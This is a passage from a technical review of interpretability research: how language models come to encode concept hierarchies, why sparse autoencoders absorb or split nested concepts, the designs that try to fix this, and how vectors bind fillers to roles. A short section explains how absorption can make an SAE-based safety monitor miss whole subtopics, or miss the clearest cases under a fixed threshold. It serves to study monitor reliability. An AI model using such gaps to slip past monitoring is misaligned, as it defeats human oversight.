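| 1.06 | Animal and plant against the other five words |

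The pattern with eigenvalue 1.20 also belongs to the top split but groups animals with flowers, so not every direction matches a distinction a person would name. The theorem orders only the leading pattern at each split.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

For the tests, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 words that are single tokens in Gemma 2B and have one clear meaning in WordNet. To build a tree, they gave each concept only one parent and skipped over concepts with no suitable word. They then sampled balanced binary subtrees of depth three, each with 15 words. Only 21 concepts had enough descendants to serve as the top of such a subtree, and the researchers sampled up to 5,000 subtrees for each.

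They then compared the k leading eigenvectors from the theory with those from the actual word vectors. The score is 1 if both sets span the same space, and k/15 on average if one set is random. Comparing whole spaces avoids having to match individual eigenvectors, which aren't always unique. In the organism tree, for example, the two finer splits have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of them is an equally good eigenvector.

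Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors scored clearly higher than the same vectors shuffled among all the words. They also scored higher than in a stricter control that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each subtree. This control keeps every similarity between the vectors but assigns them to the wrong places in the tree, so the higher scores cannot come merely from the subtree's words resembling each other.

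A curve with a different shape gave similar results, so the pattern did not depend on the exponential formula. With smaller subtrees of seven words, the number of usable top concepts rose to 144, and most still scored higher than the stricter control. The pattern also appeared in Gemma vectors that the researchers had centred but not whitened, whereas the right angles between parents and children disappeared without whitening. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, agreement with the theory was much weaker but still above both controls.

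The model based on word counts also approximately reproduces those right angles. Nava and Wyart built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park and colleagues' method for estimating concept vectors. The steps from parent to child were nearly perpendicular to the parent, though not exactly so even without noise. Approximate right angles therefore do not require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

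The word2vec results are less independent of the theory than the name suggests, because the researchers computed the vectors from the eigenvectors of the measured matrix M instead of training word2vec. The test therefore checks whether real word counts follow the tree closely enough, and they seem to. Gemma is a harder test because nothing in its training explicitly uses M. But subtrees with the same top concept share many words, so 5,000 subtrees provide far fewer than 5,000 independent tests. Balanced trees are also unusual in WordNet, where some concepts have dozens of children and others have one, and the exact theorems don't hold for irregular trees. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that they have no theory of how transformer training produces the pattern and that their work leaves out ambiguous words. Retraining a model on text with altered word counts would test the explanation more directly.

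### Hierarchies of parts

Other research studies trees in which small pieces combine into larger ones. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which produces artificial data from nested production rules. A class label expands into a string of s high-level features, each of those into s features at the next level down, and so on for L levels. An image of an animal, for example, might consist of a face, a body and a background, and the face of eyes, ears and a mouth. Every feature has m alternative expansions, which the researchers call synonyms, and no string can come from two different features. The program draws the rules at random and then fixes them. The network sees only the bottom level, a string of d = s^L symbols, and has to predict the class.

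The number of possible inputs grows extremely fast with depth. With eight classes, eight synonyms per feature, expansions of two features and three levels, it is 8⁸, or about 17 million. Networks with only two layers needed a number of examples proportional to this total. Deep networks needed about

P = n·m^L

examples, where n is the number of classes. In this case that comes to 8 × 8³ = 4,096. A fourth level would multiply the requirement by eight, to 32,768, while the number of possible inputs would rise to about 280 trillion.

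Deep networks manage this because the rules create correlations between short strings and classes. Within each class, two synonymous strings appear equally often, while other pairs generally do not. A network can therefore discover synonyms from how strongly each string is associated with each class, and then treat them alike. The formula comes from estimating when these associations become detectable. If each level uses v different features, there are mv possible short strings, and a class can produce any one of them in m^L/(mv) ways on average. Random differences between classes have a relative size of one over the square root of that number. A training set of P examples contains about P/(nmv) examples of a given class and string, so the relative sampling noise is one over the square root of P/(nmv). The noise falls below the differences when P exceeds n·m^L.

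Cagnetta and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They replaced strings with synonyms and found that a network's internal representations stopped changing in response once the training set reached about the size the formula predicts. They also built a version of the task with the same nested structure but no association between short strings and classes. Deep networks then performed close to chance, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible examples. For a network to learn a hierarchy, the hierarchy has to produce simple correlations in the data.

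### Local rules first in diffusion models

In the classification task, networks learned the synonyms at all levels together. Image and text generators, which receive no class label, learned the lower levels first. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, trained diffusion models on strings from the random hierarchy model. They generated 1,024 strings from each model and checked which levels of rules the strings obeyed. Models with little training data produced strings whose neighbouring symbols fitted together but whose larger parts did not. Learning the rules at level ℓ required a number of examples proportional to m^(ℓ+1), so each level required m times as much data as the one below.

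The strength of a correlation again explains this. A symbol is more informative about its neighbours than about symbols in distant branches of the tree. Each extra level divides the squared correlation with a distant group by m, so the model needs m times as many examples to distinguish it from noise. Favero and colleagues also found that a simple algorithm for grouping strings by their correlations needed about as much data as the diffusion model.

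They looked for the same order in real data. A text diffusion model trained on about 10 billion tokens from web pages produced locally plausible phrases after a billion tokens but not yet coherent sentences, and the distance over which its words were correlated kept growing as training continued. For images, they trained a model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and used the layers of an image classifier to compare its output with real pictures. Early layers respond to local detail and later ones to whole objects, and the generated images came to match real ones in the early layers first. These results fit the theory, but no one knows the production rules of photographs or web pages, so the experiments cannot test the formula itself.

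This order only appears to contradict progressive differentiation, in which learning starts at the top of the tree, because production rules describe a tree of parts and progressive differentiation concerns a tree of kinds. Networks learn the rules for neighbouring symbols early because neighbours are strongly correlated, whereas they learn the distinction between animals and plants early because many properties depend on it. Results about production rules therefore cannot be used to predict whether a network will learn "bird" before "robin".

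### What word counts leave open

Nava and Wyart write that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", which leaves open what a network does with it. Gemma's word vectors directly determine its output scores, but it is less clear whether the split between animals and plants helps the model reason, for example when it infers that an unfamiliar animal breathes. In the network of Saxe and colleagues, the geometry does control such inferences, but that network has only one middle layer and no other way to make them. To test this in a language model, researchers would have to remove the direction for the split in an earlier layer and check whether inferences about animals in general get worse while finer distinctions remain intact. The weak agreement in the middle layers gives some reason to doubt that the result would be simple.

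Distance in the tree also doesn't show which concepts include which. "Bird" is two links from both "organism" and "fish", so the theory assigns both pairs the same value, f(2) = 0.166, although only "organism" includes "bird". A network could recover some of this information from the complete pattern of distances, or from the direction that contrasts broad words with narrow ones.

It is also unclear whether co-occurrence can explain the categories that networks learn from images. The ImageNet experiment examined how local details combine into coherent pictures, not whether the model groups robins with other birds. Objects that appear in the same photograph, like a bird and a branch, often belong to the same scene rather than the same kind. Shared visual properties seem a more likely source of categories, since feathers, beaks and wings tend to occur together. If so, learning from images would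 resemble learning from the table of canaries and roses more than learning from word counts. We would also expect characteristic errors, such as grouping dolphins with fish because their outlines are similar, even though dolphins are mammals. In image generators that work from text, some of the hierarchy could instead come from the language model that processes the prompt, so an experiment would have to separate the two sources.

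## Whether sparse autoencoders recover hierarchies

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without concept labels, so they might show which hierarchies a network has learned. But a standard SAE produces a flat list of latents, with no record of which concepts include others. Its training can also favour a latent that responds to a broad concept but misses some instances of it. Researchers call this feature absorption, and several newer SAE designs try to prevent it.

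### Why sparsity works against nested concepts

Let p be the direction for "bird" and c the direction for whatever sets robins apart from other birds. Every robin is a bird, so c never occurs without p. With p = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), the network represents a generic bird as (1, 0) and a robin as (1, 1).

A dictionary with the entries p and c uses one active latent to rebuild the generic bird and two to rebuild the robin. If the entries are p and p + c instead, the robin needs only one, provided that the "bird" latent stays at zero. Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, but the training objective adds a penalty λ for each active latent, so the loss on every robin is λ lower with the second dictionary. Training therefore favours a "bird" latent that stays at zero on robins.

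A simple encoder can produce this behaviour. If the "bird" latent takes the inner product of its input with (1, −1), the result is 1 for the generic bird and 0 for the robin. The other latent can use (0, 1), which gives 0 for the generic bird and 1 for the robin. The smoother penalty used in practice instead of the count, the sum of the activations, also favours the combined entry. With dictionary entries of length one, the penalty for a robin is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate entries and √2 ≈ 1.41 with the combined one.

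Sparsity also favours merging independent attributes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) points out that a single latent for "red triangle" is sparser than one for "red" and one for "triangle". However, merging takes more latents. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if the SAE keeps them apart and 100 if it combines them. A bird category with ten species needs 11 latents whether or not the species latents absorb the category. An SAE that separates colours from shapes could therefore still let a robin latent absorb the bird category.

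The general latent can also disappear, which researchers call feature splitting. An SAE might have latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. The direction for punctuation then exists only as a part of the dictionary entries for the specific marks.

Under other conditions, the narrow latents disappear instead. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for this. Suppose k children of one concept are present at once, and each adds its own perpendicular vector of length α to the direction they share. Separate latents for the children cost kλ. One shared latent costs λ plus an error of kα², which is less if

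λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.28 for ten. With one child there is no threshold, because the shared latent saves nothing. A picture of mixed fruit is therefore more likely to lose its specific latents than a picture of a single apple. The paper calls this absorption too, although here the parent latent replaces the child latents.

Some nested concepts would be hard to separate even without a penalty. A latent with a standard encoder responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot separate robins from all other birds if the robins lie in the middle of the cloud of birds. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that several latents together can pick out such a group by excluding different neighbours. This fails if other birds are scattered among the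 robins.

### Consequences for monitoring and steering

Suppose a company uses a latent for "medicine" to flag conversations about medicines. Insulin accounts for 2% of these conversations and has its own latent, which has absorbed the general one and fires in its place. The monitor could then miss every conversation about insulin but still catch the other 98%, so it would look reliable in a test on a random sample.

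The network's representation still contains the information that the robin is a bird, even though the SAE's description omits it. In the two-vector example, the inner product of p with the robin's representation (1, 1) is still 1, so a linear probe along p would classify the robin as a bird.

Absorption also affects steering. Setting the "medicine" latent to zero to remove the concept leaves representations of insulin unchanged, because the dictionary entry for insulin contains the direction for medicine. Using the general latent and all of its children would solve both problems, but this requires knowing which latents are its children.

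### How researchers detect absorption

David Chanin and colleagues described absorption in 2024 using the first letters of words, which a program can check without human labelling. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) outlines the test. A linear probe finds the direction for a feature such as "starts with E". Another small probe selects the latents that best predict the letter, and the researchers count the cases these latents miss. Typically, a latent responds to other words starting with E but not to "elephant", which has its own latent. The researchers use the same task to measure splitting, by checking whether adding another latent raises the detection score by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

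The word "elephant" always starts with E, so the first-letter test includes the condition that causes absorption, where one feature is present whenever another is. But this relation comes from spelling, so a good score does not show that an SAE has recovered categories such as "animal".

In a small language model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a case closer to ordinary categories. One latent in an SAE with 300 latents responded to female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", because a separate latent did.

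Larger dictionaries tend to make absorption worse. Bussmann and colleagues cite a study that compared two SAEs, one twice the size of the other. Only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts, and the rest represented the smaller SAE's concepts more sparsely. How often absorption occurs therefore depends on the SAE's size and sparsity.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders its latents and requires the first m₁ of them to rebuild the input alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The main part of its loss is

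Σₘ ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m latents)‖²,

where the sum runs over the chosen sizes m.

In the bird example, if the smallest dictionary contains only the "bird" latent and that latent activates on a robin, the dictionary reconstructs (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), a squared error of 1. If the latent doesn't activate, the dictionary reconstructs (0, 0), a squared error of 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the loss for each robin and subtracts λ, so it no longer lowers the loss unless λ is greater than 1.

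To test the idea, the researchers generated data from a tree of yes/no features, each with its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. A feature could occur only if its parent did. They gave each SAE as many latents as there were features. When a child feature was present, the parent's latent was inactive in the standard SAE but active in the Matryoshka SAE. For Gemma-2-2B, they also report that the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption and allowed more precise removal of chosen concepts, with slightly worse reconstruction.

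The nested loss can distort a broad concept in another way. If half of all birds in the data were robins, the best single direction for rebuilding them would be about (0.85, 0.53), which leans towards robins, rather than (1, 0). This overlap was small in the test on artificial data. The order of the latents also reflects how much each one reduces the error, not how broad it is, so a common narrow concept could enter the smallest dictionary before a rare broad one. A Matryoshka SAE also doesn't record which later latents belong under which earlier one.

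### Dictionaries with a built-in tree

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) build parent-child links into the SAE. They attach a small SAE, whose latents are the children, to every top-level latent. This follows the geometric theory that a child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus an offset. For the input "corgi", the top level might activate "dog". The small SAE attached to "dog" runs only after "dog" activates. It projects the input into a space of a few dimensions, activates one child, and adds the result to the vector for "dog". The loss includes an extra term, with a weight of 0.1, for the error in reconstructing the input from the top-level latents alone.

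The hierarchical SAE was trained on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the vectors more accurately than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level latents, with little extra computation. It also showed less absorption on the first-letter test, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger.

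The researchers also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each version. They report that English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight latents in the hierarchical SAE, compared with 3.1 in the standard one. For French and Spanish, the averages were 5.1 and 4.4. The gain is modest but consistent across all six language pairs.

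The evidence that the child features make sense consists of examples. A parent feature for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who", which fits a hierarchy of kinds. Another parent, for marriage, has children for divorce and engagement, and a third, for the San Francisco Bay Area, has a child for Stanford. Divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area, so the SAE seems to have learned topics and subtopics as well as categories.

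Cao and colleagues question the usual test for parents and children, which checks whether the parent is active whenever the child is. In one of their trained SAEs, a latent with no discernible meaning was active on 20% of the test tokens. These included the tokens on which many specific latents were active, so it counted as the parent of all of them. A latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" appeared to have a child for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on political words.

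They therefore add a condition. If d is the true direction of the child concept, estimated with a probe, then the dictionary entries of both parent and child must align with it. The score is the smaller of the two inner products:

min(d·d_child, d·d_parent).

This test rejects the political child of the time latent, because the time direction contributes little to representing "Republican". But it does not detect absorption, so a genuine parent has to pass both tests. In the bird example, the entries p and p + c both align with the direction for robins, even if the "bird" latent never responds to robins.

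The Tree SAE's training is designed to meet both conditions. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent, and the SAE sets the latent to zero unless its parent is active. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must also reconstruct the input without the lower ones. Every few thousand training steps, the algorithm moves unused children to parents that still have large errors.

In layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs did roughly as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did better than a standard SAE. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the vectors more accurately than either. To count hierarchical pairs, the researchers sampled 100 parents per SAE and checked whether parent and child were both among the five latents most aligned with the probe for the child. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other designs. The test favours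 Tree SAEs because their training encourages the alignment it measures. Some of their pairs still failed it, and they had more unused latents than other SAEs.

In a tree, each latent can have only one parent, which doesn't suit concepts with several, such as "mother". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes an SAE that allows several parents per child. A case study of one child latent measured how well its parents accounted for the child's contribution to new data. The best single parent scored 0.25, the best pair 0.45, and the full set 0.55.

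### An evaluation on images

Each of these papers uses its own tests. Grandien and colleagues compared six SAE designs using the same seven requirements, which they illustrate with a "tennis" latent and its children.

| Requirement | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | "Tennis" stands for one recognisable thing | How similar the images that activate a latent are |
| Abstractness | "Tennis" is broader than "tennis racket" | Whether the parent's images are more varied than the child's |
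| Sibling similarity | Rackets and serves both belong to tennis | How similar the children's typical images are |
| Implication | "Tennis" is active whenever "racket" is | Share of the child's images on which the parent is active |
| Dominance | "Tennis" is at least as active as "racket" | Share of their common images on which this holds |
| Refinement | "Tennis" usually appears with a child | Share of the parent's images on which some child is active |
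| Correlation | A stronger "racket" does not mean a weaker "tennis" | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

The researchers checked the measures of abstractness and sibling similarity on ImageNet's known category tree. Parent categories were more varied than their child categories in 94% of pairs. The measures compute similarity from a neural network's image representations, so they only approximate human judgement.

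The SAEs had about 6,100 latents, with 64 active at a time. The researchers trained them on representations from CLIP, from DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and from the multimodal language model Gemma-4 E2B. The hierarchical SAE had a built-in tree. For the other designs, they drew an arrow from one latent to another if the first was active in at least 90% of the cases in which the second was, weighting each case by how strongly the second was active. They then removed isolated fragments and latents with very many children, and measured the result on new images. The table shows averages for CLIP.

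| SAE design | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or deeper | Variance not rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 80 | 11.0% |
| Separate groups of latents | 974 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| Hierarchical SAE | 6,137 | 0 | 11.5% |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 6.1% |

Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. It reconstructed the representations best but produced no hierarchy, because similar latents were rarely active together. When the researchers linked latents by a different rule, the parent was active on only 12% of the images where the child was active. Cao and colleagues also found that matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but more absorption than a standard SAE. Good reconstruction therefore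 does not show that an SAE has kept its broad concepts.

Only one design, a version of the Matryoshka SAE, produced many latents below the second level. It has to rebuild each input from its 64 strongest latents, then from its 128 strongest, and so on. Its second level was clearly more specific than its first, but deeper levels were about as specific as the second. Some of the apparent depth may come from near-duplicates, since around 1,700 latents overlapped heavily with a sibling (more than half of the images that activated either one activated both).

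The evaluation also identified a milder problem, soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. The example with birds shows why reconstruction error does not prevent this. Let an input be p + s·c, where s measures how typical a robin it is. If the dictionary entry for "robin" is c + ½p and its activation is s, the "bird" latent needs an activation of only 1 − s/2:

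(1 − s/2)p + s(c + ½p) = p + s·c.

The reconstruction is exact for every s, yet the "bird" latent falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as s rises from 0.4 to 1. Parents and children were positively correlated on average in every design for which the researchers report the correlation, but each design also had a substantial number of families in which the parent weakened as its children strengthened. In those families, a monitor with a fixed threshold on the parent latent could miss the clearest examples of a child.

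The hierarchical SAE did worst on meaning. Its parents were active with their children by design, but many children responded to images with nothing in common. One parent stood for kitchens and living rooms, and its children had no clear connection to either. This seems to contradict Muchane and colleagues, but they used text, far more training data and up to about 16,000 parents, compared with 361 in the image study. They also selected the examples they showed and did not measure how many children made sense. The result on images casts doubt on the general claim but does not show that the design fails on language.

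Grandien and colleagues saw broadly similar patterns across the three networks and conclude that the difficulties come from how SAEs are trained. If they are right, a shallow hierarchy in an SAE is weak evidence that the network's own hierarchy is shallow.

### Sensible trees, firing patterns and interventions

The claim that the learned trees look sensible has the best support, at least for two levels. In one example from CLIP, a "birds" latent has various types of bird beneath it, and a latent for chickens has roosters, hens and eggs. The same family includes angels, probably because they have wings. Another family puts swimming pools and billiards tables under "pool", because CLIP learned from captions as well as images and so can group different kinds of things that share a word.

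Testing whether the parent is active whenever the child is active is less informative. Standard SAEs often fail this test, as the first-letter results show. In the image study, the 90% rule selected pairs that passed, and the hierarchical SAE and Tree SAE are designed so that a child cannot be active without its parent. High scores in these cases mostly reflect the selection or the design.

Little of the evidence addresses whether intervening on a parent affects all of its children. Grandien and colleagues ran no interventions. *When Trees Are Not Enough* reports that changing the leading latent for a concept had 21% more effect per active latent in its design than in the standard one, but this does not show whether a parent's effect reaches every child. Activation patterns can't show this either. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that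 the effect of steering varies between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, intervened at several levels of a hierarchy. They used a hierarchical SAE to find narrower concepts, such as types of ingredient in artificial kitchen scenes, then trained a new network to predict these concepts and base its answers on them. Correcting the network's concept predictions often improved its answers, though some corrections had no effect or made them worse. But they had built the hierarchy into this network, so the experiment is weak evidence about networks trained without one.

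For the same reason, an SAE that imposes a tree cannot by itself show that the network has one. The hierarchical SAE in the image study would have had 361 parents with 16 children each whatever the network had learned. Comparing real families with scrambled ones helps. *HiPACE* tests WordNet families against groups with randomly chosen siblings, using families held out when the measure was chosen.

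An intervention test would need similar care. In a Tree SAE, setting the "bird" latent to zero also switches off "robin", so the reconstruction loses the child's contribution c as well as the parent's contribution p. The output would change for robins even if the network didn't use the link between robins and birds. Researchers would have to subtract only the parent's contribution, leave the children's activations unchanged, and check that the model stops treating robins, owls and penguins as birds but still distinguishes them from one another.

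## How vectors can encode which object fills which role

A sparse autoencoder describes a representation as a sum of dictionary entries, and a sum has no order. For a hierarchy this does little harm, since "robin" plus "bird" means the same as "bird" plus "robin". It becomes a problem when a scene contains two objects, as with the duck and the capybara. Suppose a network uses these vectors:

- red = (2, 1)
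- blue = (1, 3)
- cube = (1, 0)
- sphere = (1, 1)

A red cube is then (3, 1) and a blue sphere is (2, 4), which add up to (5, 5). A blue cube is (2, 3) and a red sphere is (3, 2), which also add up to (5, 5). Longer vectors would not distinguish the two scenes, because both sums contain the same four vectors. Greff and colleagues call this the superposition catastrophe and trace the observation to Rosenblatt in 1961.

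To tell the scenes apart, the network has to bind each colour to its shape. Each shape can be a role and its colour the filler, just as "John loves Mary" has one role for the person who loves and another for the person who is loved.

### Separate slots

The simplest solution is to give each object its own part of the vector and place the parts end to end:

r = (x₁, x₂, …, xₖ).

The red cube and blue sphere become (3, 1, 2, 4), and the blue cube and red sphere become (2, 3, 3, 2). Storing k objects takes k times as many entries as storing one, and a fixed-length vector has a fixed number of slots. Transformers avoid this limit because each token position acts as a slot, so a longer input provides more slots.

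Slots fail in different ways depending on how the network assigns objects to them. If the slots are interchangeable, (3, 1, 2, 4) and (2, 4, 3, 1) describe the same scene, and the network needs some way to keep the slots from all representing the same object. If each slot belongs to a location, an object that moves changes slots, and the network may no longer identify it as the same object. If each slot belongs to a category, the slots cannot represent two cubes at once. Greff and colleagues add that the slots need a common format. Otherwise the code for "red" in one slot is unrelated to the code for "red" in another, and the network cannot easily compare the two objects.

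### A vector for every combination

A network could also learn an unrelated vector for each combination and add those:

r = v(red cube) + v(blue sphere).

Suppose red cube, red sphere, blue cube and blue sphere each have their own vector, all perpendicular. With coordinates in that order, a red cube with a blue sphere is (1, 0, 0, 1), and a red sphere with a blue cube is (0, 1, 1, 0). But the number of vectors grows quickly. Ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten materials need 10,000 vectors, one for each combination. Recording which of two such objects is on the left would take 100 million, one for each ordered pair.

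This scheme also gives the network no way to handle a new combination. Learning vectors for "red cube" and "green sphere" doesn't determine the vector for "green cube". Networks may still adopt something like this scheme. Greff and colleagues cite a study in which recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, used dedicated units for particular items when they had to remember several objects.

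### A matrix for every role

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme that reuses the same filler vectors in every role. Each role has its own matrix, which transforms the filler before the network adds everything up:

r = Ax + By.

Let red be (2, 1) and blue be (1, 3). Let A, the matrix for the cube's colour, leave a vector unchanged, and let B, the matrix for the sphere's colour, swap its two entries. A red cube with a blue sphere is then encoded as (2, 1) + (3, 1) = (5, 2), and a blue cube with a red sphere as (1, 3) + (1, 2) = (2, 5).

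The result has no more dimensions than a single filler, so the scheme is compact, but the fillers interfere with each other. To check whether the cube is red, the network takes the inner product of r with A·red, and the sphere's colour adds an error. If the vectors have unit length and the matrices are random rotations in n dimensions, k other items add a typical error of √(k/n) to a correct reading of 1. In 1,000 dimensions, nine other items add an error of about 0.09, and 99 add about 0.31. The scheme therefore becomes gradually less reliable as the scene gets more crowded.

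Multiplying each object's vector by a matrix for its role and adding the results can also represent trees. If a node with children c₁ and c₂ has the vector M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, each child can itself be such a sum. The left child of a right child is multiplied by M₂M₁ and the right child of a left child by M₁M₂, and these products generally differ. A transformer's attention layers do something similar. They multiply information from other tokens by a matrix and add it to the current token. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is inexact. For example, the matrices in a trained transformer may not keep different roles distinct.

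### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky proposed tensor products for this purpose in 1990. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a matrix, and then adds up the matrices for all the pairs:

R = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₖrₖᵀ.

Binding red to cube gives a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). Binding blue to sphere gives rows (1, 1) and (3, 3). The scene is their sum, with rows (3, 1) and (4, 3). The scene with the colours swapped has rows (3, 2) and (4, 1).

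To retrieve the cube's colour, we need a vector u whose inner product is 1 with cube and 0 with sphere, such as (1, −1). Multiplying the first scene's matrix by u gives (3 − 1, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), which is red. For the sphere, u = (0, 1) retrieves (1, 3), which is blue. Using the cube vector as u would give (3, 4), a mixture of both colours, because the vectors for cube and sphere overlap.

Retrieval is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If role vectors have only two entries, adding a cone to the scene breaks this condition. Size is a bigger problem, because binding a filler to a role with 1,000 entries each produces a million numbers, and binding the result to another such role produces a billion. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) describes a family of methods that compress the product back to the length of a single vector. When such a vector stores several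 pairs, retrieval returns the filler plus noise from the other pairs.

The method of compression affects how well fillers can be retrieved. *Sutra* (2026) found that multiplying two vectors entry by entry worked badly when the vectors were correlated. It instead gave each role a random rotation, which can be reversed exactly.

The schemes overlap, though their formulas look different. If the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each filler gets its own column, so the tensor product is a set of slots. If a linear map compresses the tensor product, each role acts as a fixed matrix applied to its filler, which gives the formula Ax + By again.

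### Pointers and shared tags

The remaining schemes leave each item in its own vector and add information about which items belong together. Suppose a text lists the words "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" in that order and then explains which colour goes with which shape. A pointer adds the position of one token to the vector of another:

r = tᵢ + Apⱼ,

where tᵢ is the vector of the token at position i and pⱼ stands for position j. For a red cube and a blue sphere, "cube" points to position 1 and "sphere" to position 2. Exchanging the pointers exchanges the colours. This takes little space, but the network has to follow the pointer before it can use the colour, and a probe for "red" at "cube" may find nothing.

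With shared tags, two tokens belong together if a certain matrix maps them to nearly the same vector:

A_id·tᵢ ≈ A_id·tⱼ.

In the example, "red" and "cube" might both have the tag 0.2, and "blue" and "sphere" the tag 0.8. Tags that are too close together cause mix-ups. Giving "John" and "Mary" the same tag also shows only that they are in the same relation, not who loves whom, which requires a separate mark for each role.

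Tags are an old idea in theories of the brain, in which neurons might tag features of the same object by firing at the same moment. Greff and colleagues point out that this is difficult when two objects are red, because the single feature for red then needs two tags. This is less of a problem for a language model, since each mention of "red" has its own token. Wattenberg and Viégas take their version of tags from research on trained language models.

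### What binding does to a dictionary of concepts

These schemes affect what a sparse autoencoder can find. In the matrix example, red is (2, 1) as the colour of the cube and (1, 2) as the colour of the sphere. With random matrices and many dimensions, the two vectors would be almost perpendicular. Wattenberg and Viégas consider representations of the form x + Ay, where x and y each contain a few of m concepts. A good sparse autoencoder would find 2m dictionary entries, two for each concept, and they call these duplicates echo features. A researcher would see two latents for red, each active for only some red objects, with no sign that they are related.

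Tensor products could pose a bigger problem. If x and y can each contain any of m concepts, there are m² combinations, or a million for 1,000 concepts, and each can have its own dictionary entry. Many of these combinations would be too rare to find. If "inspiring" and "architecture" each appear in one text in 1,000, independently of each other, they appear together in one text in a million. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for what the dictionary misses in this way.

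They see a possible real case in an early dictionary for a language model. It had no latent for English prepositions in general, but it had separate latents for prepositions in scientific contexts and in discussions of poetry. This is weak evidence for binding, because the sparsity penalty alone can split a general concept into specific ones, as it did with punctuation.

Probes and dictionaries could miss these tags. The tag 0.2 might belong to a cube in one text and to John in the next, so it has no meaning of its own. Tags matter only in whether they match each other, and a probe or dictionary that examines one vector at a time cannot detect a match.

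Echo features might also explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for steering it. Suppose one layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token to each token:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁.

If v is the direction for toxic content, the new representation can contain both v, from the current word, and Av, from the previous word. A probe trained only on the last word of each prompt may learn Av, because that last word is often a harmless function word. Subtracting Av would then have little effect if the model relies mainly on v to predict the next word. To steer the model, a researcher would need to subtract both v and Av, and would have to find the right proportions by experiment.

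Wattenberg and Viégas call these arguments conjectural and suggest several ways to test them. Researchers could train small networks on tasks that require binding and examine which scheme emerges. They could also build artificial representations with a known scheme and examine which features a sparse autoencoder extracts from them. To find echo features in a real model, they could look for a single matrix that maps many latents to their apparent duplicates. To study relations, they could train dictionaries on the differences between token vectors.

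### Small networks that have to learn order

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran the first of these tests in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained four types of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. An encoder turned each list into one or more vectors, and a decoder produced the answer from them. They then fitted a compressed tensor product, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, to the encoder's vectors. To test the fit, they gave the decoder the formula's output in place of the encoder's and counted how often the whole answer was still correct.

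When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the formula worked in all 12 combinations of network and task, with average accuracies of at least 97%. When every letter had the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, it worked poorly except for networks trained to sort letters into alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. This is good evidence that networks learn to bind letters to positions when the task requires it, and may not otherwise.

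The formula's success does not show which scheme a network uses. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major ways of binding vectors by multiplication are special cases of their formula. Even a scheme that gives every combination an unrelated vector can be written this way. If the filler vectors have at least as many entries as there are fillers, the tensor product can give each pair of filler and role its own cell, and W can then map each cell to any vector.

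To rule this out, the researchers left some pairs out when fitting the formula, such as the letter C in third place, and tested it on lists that contained them. If the network stored every pair as an unrelated vector, the formula could place the letters in n unseen pairs correctly only by chance, which is 1/n! of the time, or 17% for three. The formula did much better than chance in almost all the networks, although some results varied widely between runs. It failed for the transformer that interleaved letters. The networks therefore mostly seem to reuse each letter's vector across positions. This excludes unrelated vectors as the whole explanation but does not distinguish role matrices from other compressed tensor products.

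### A search for echo features

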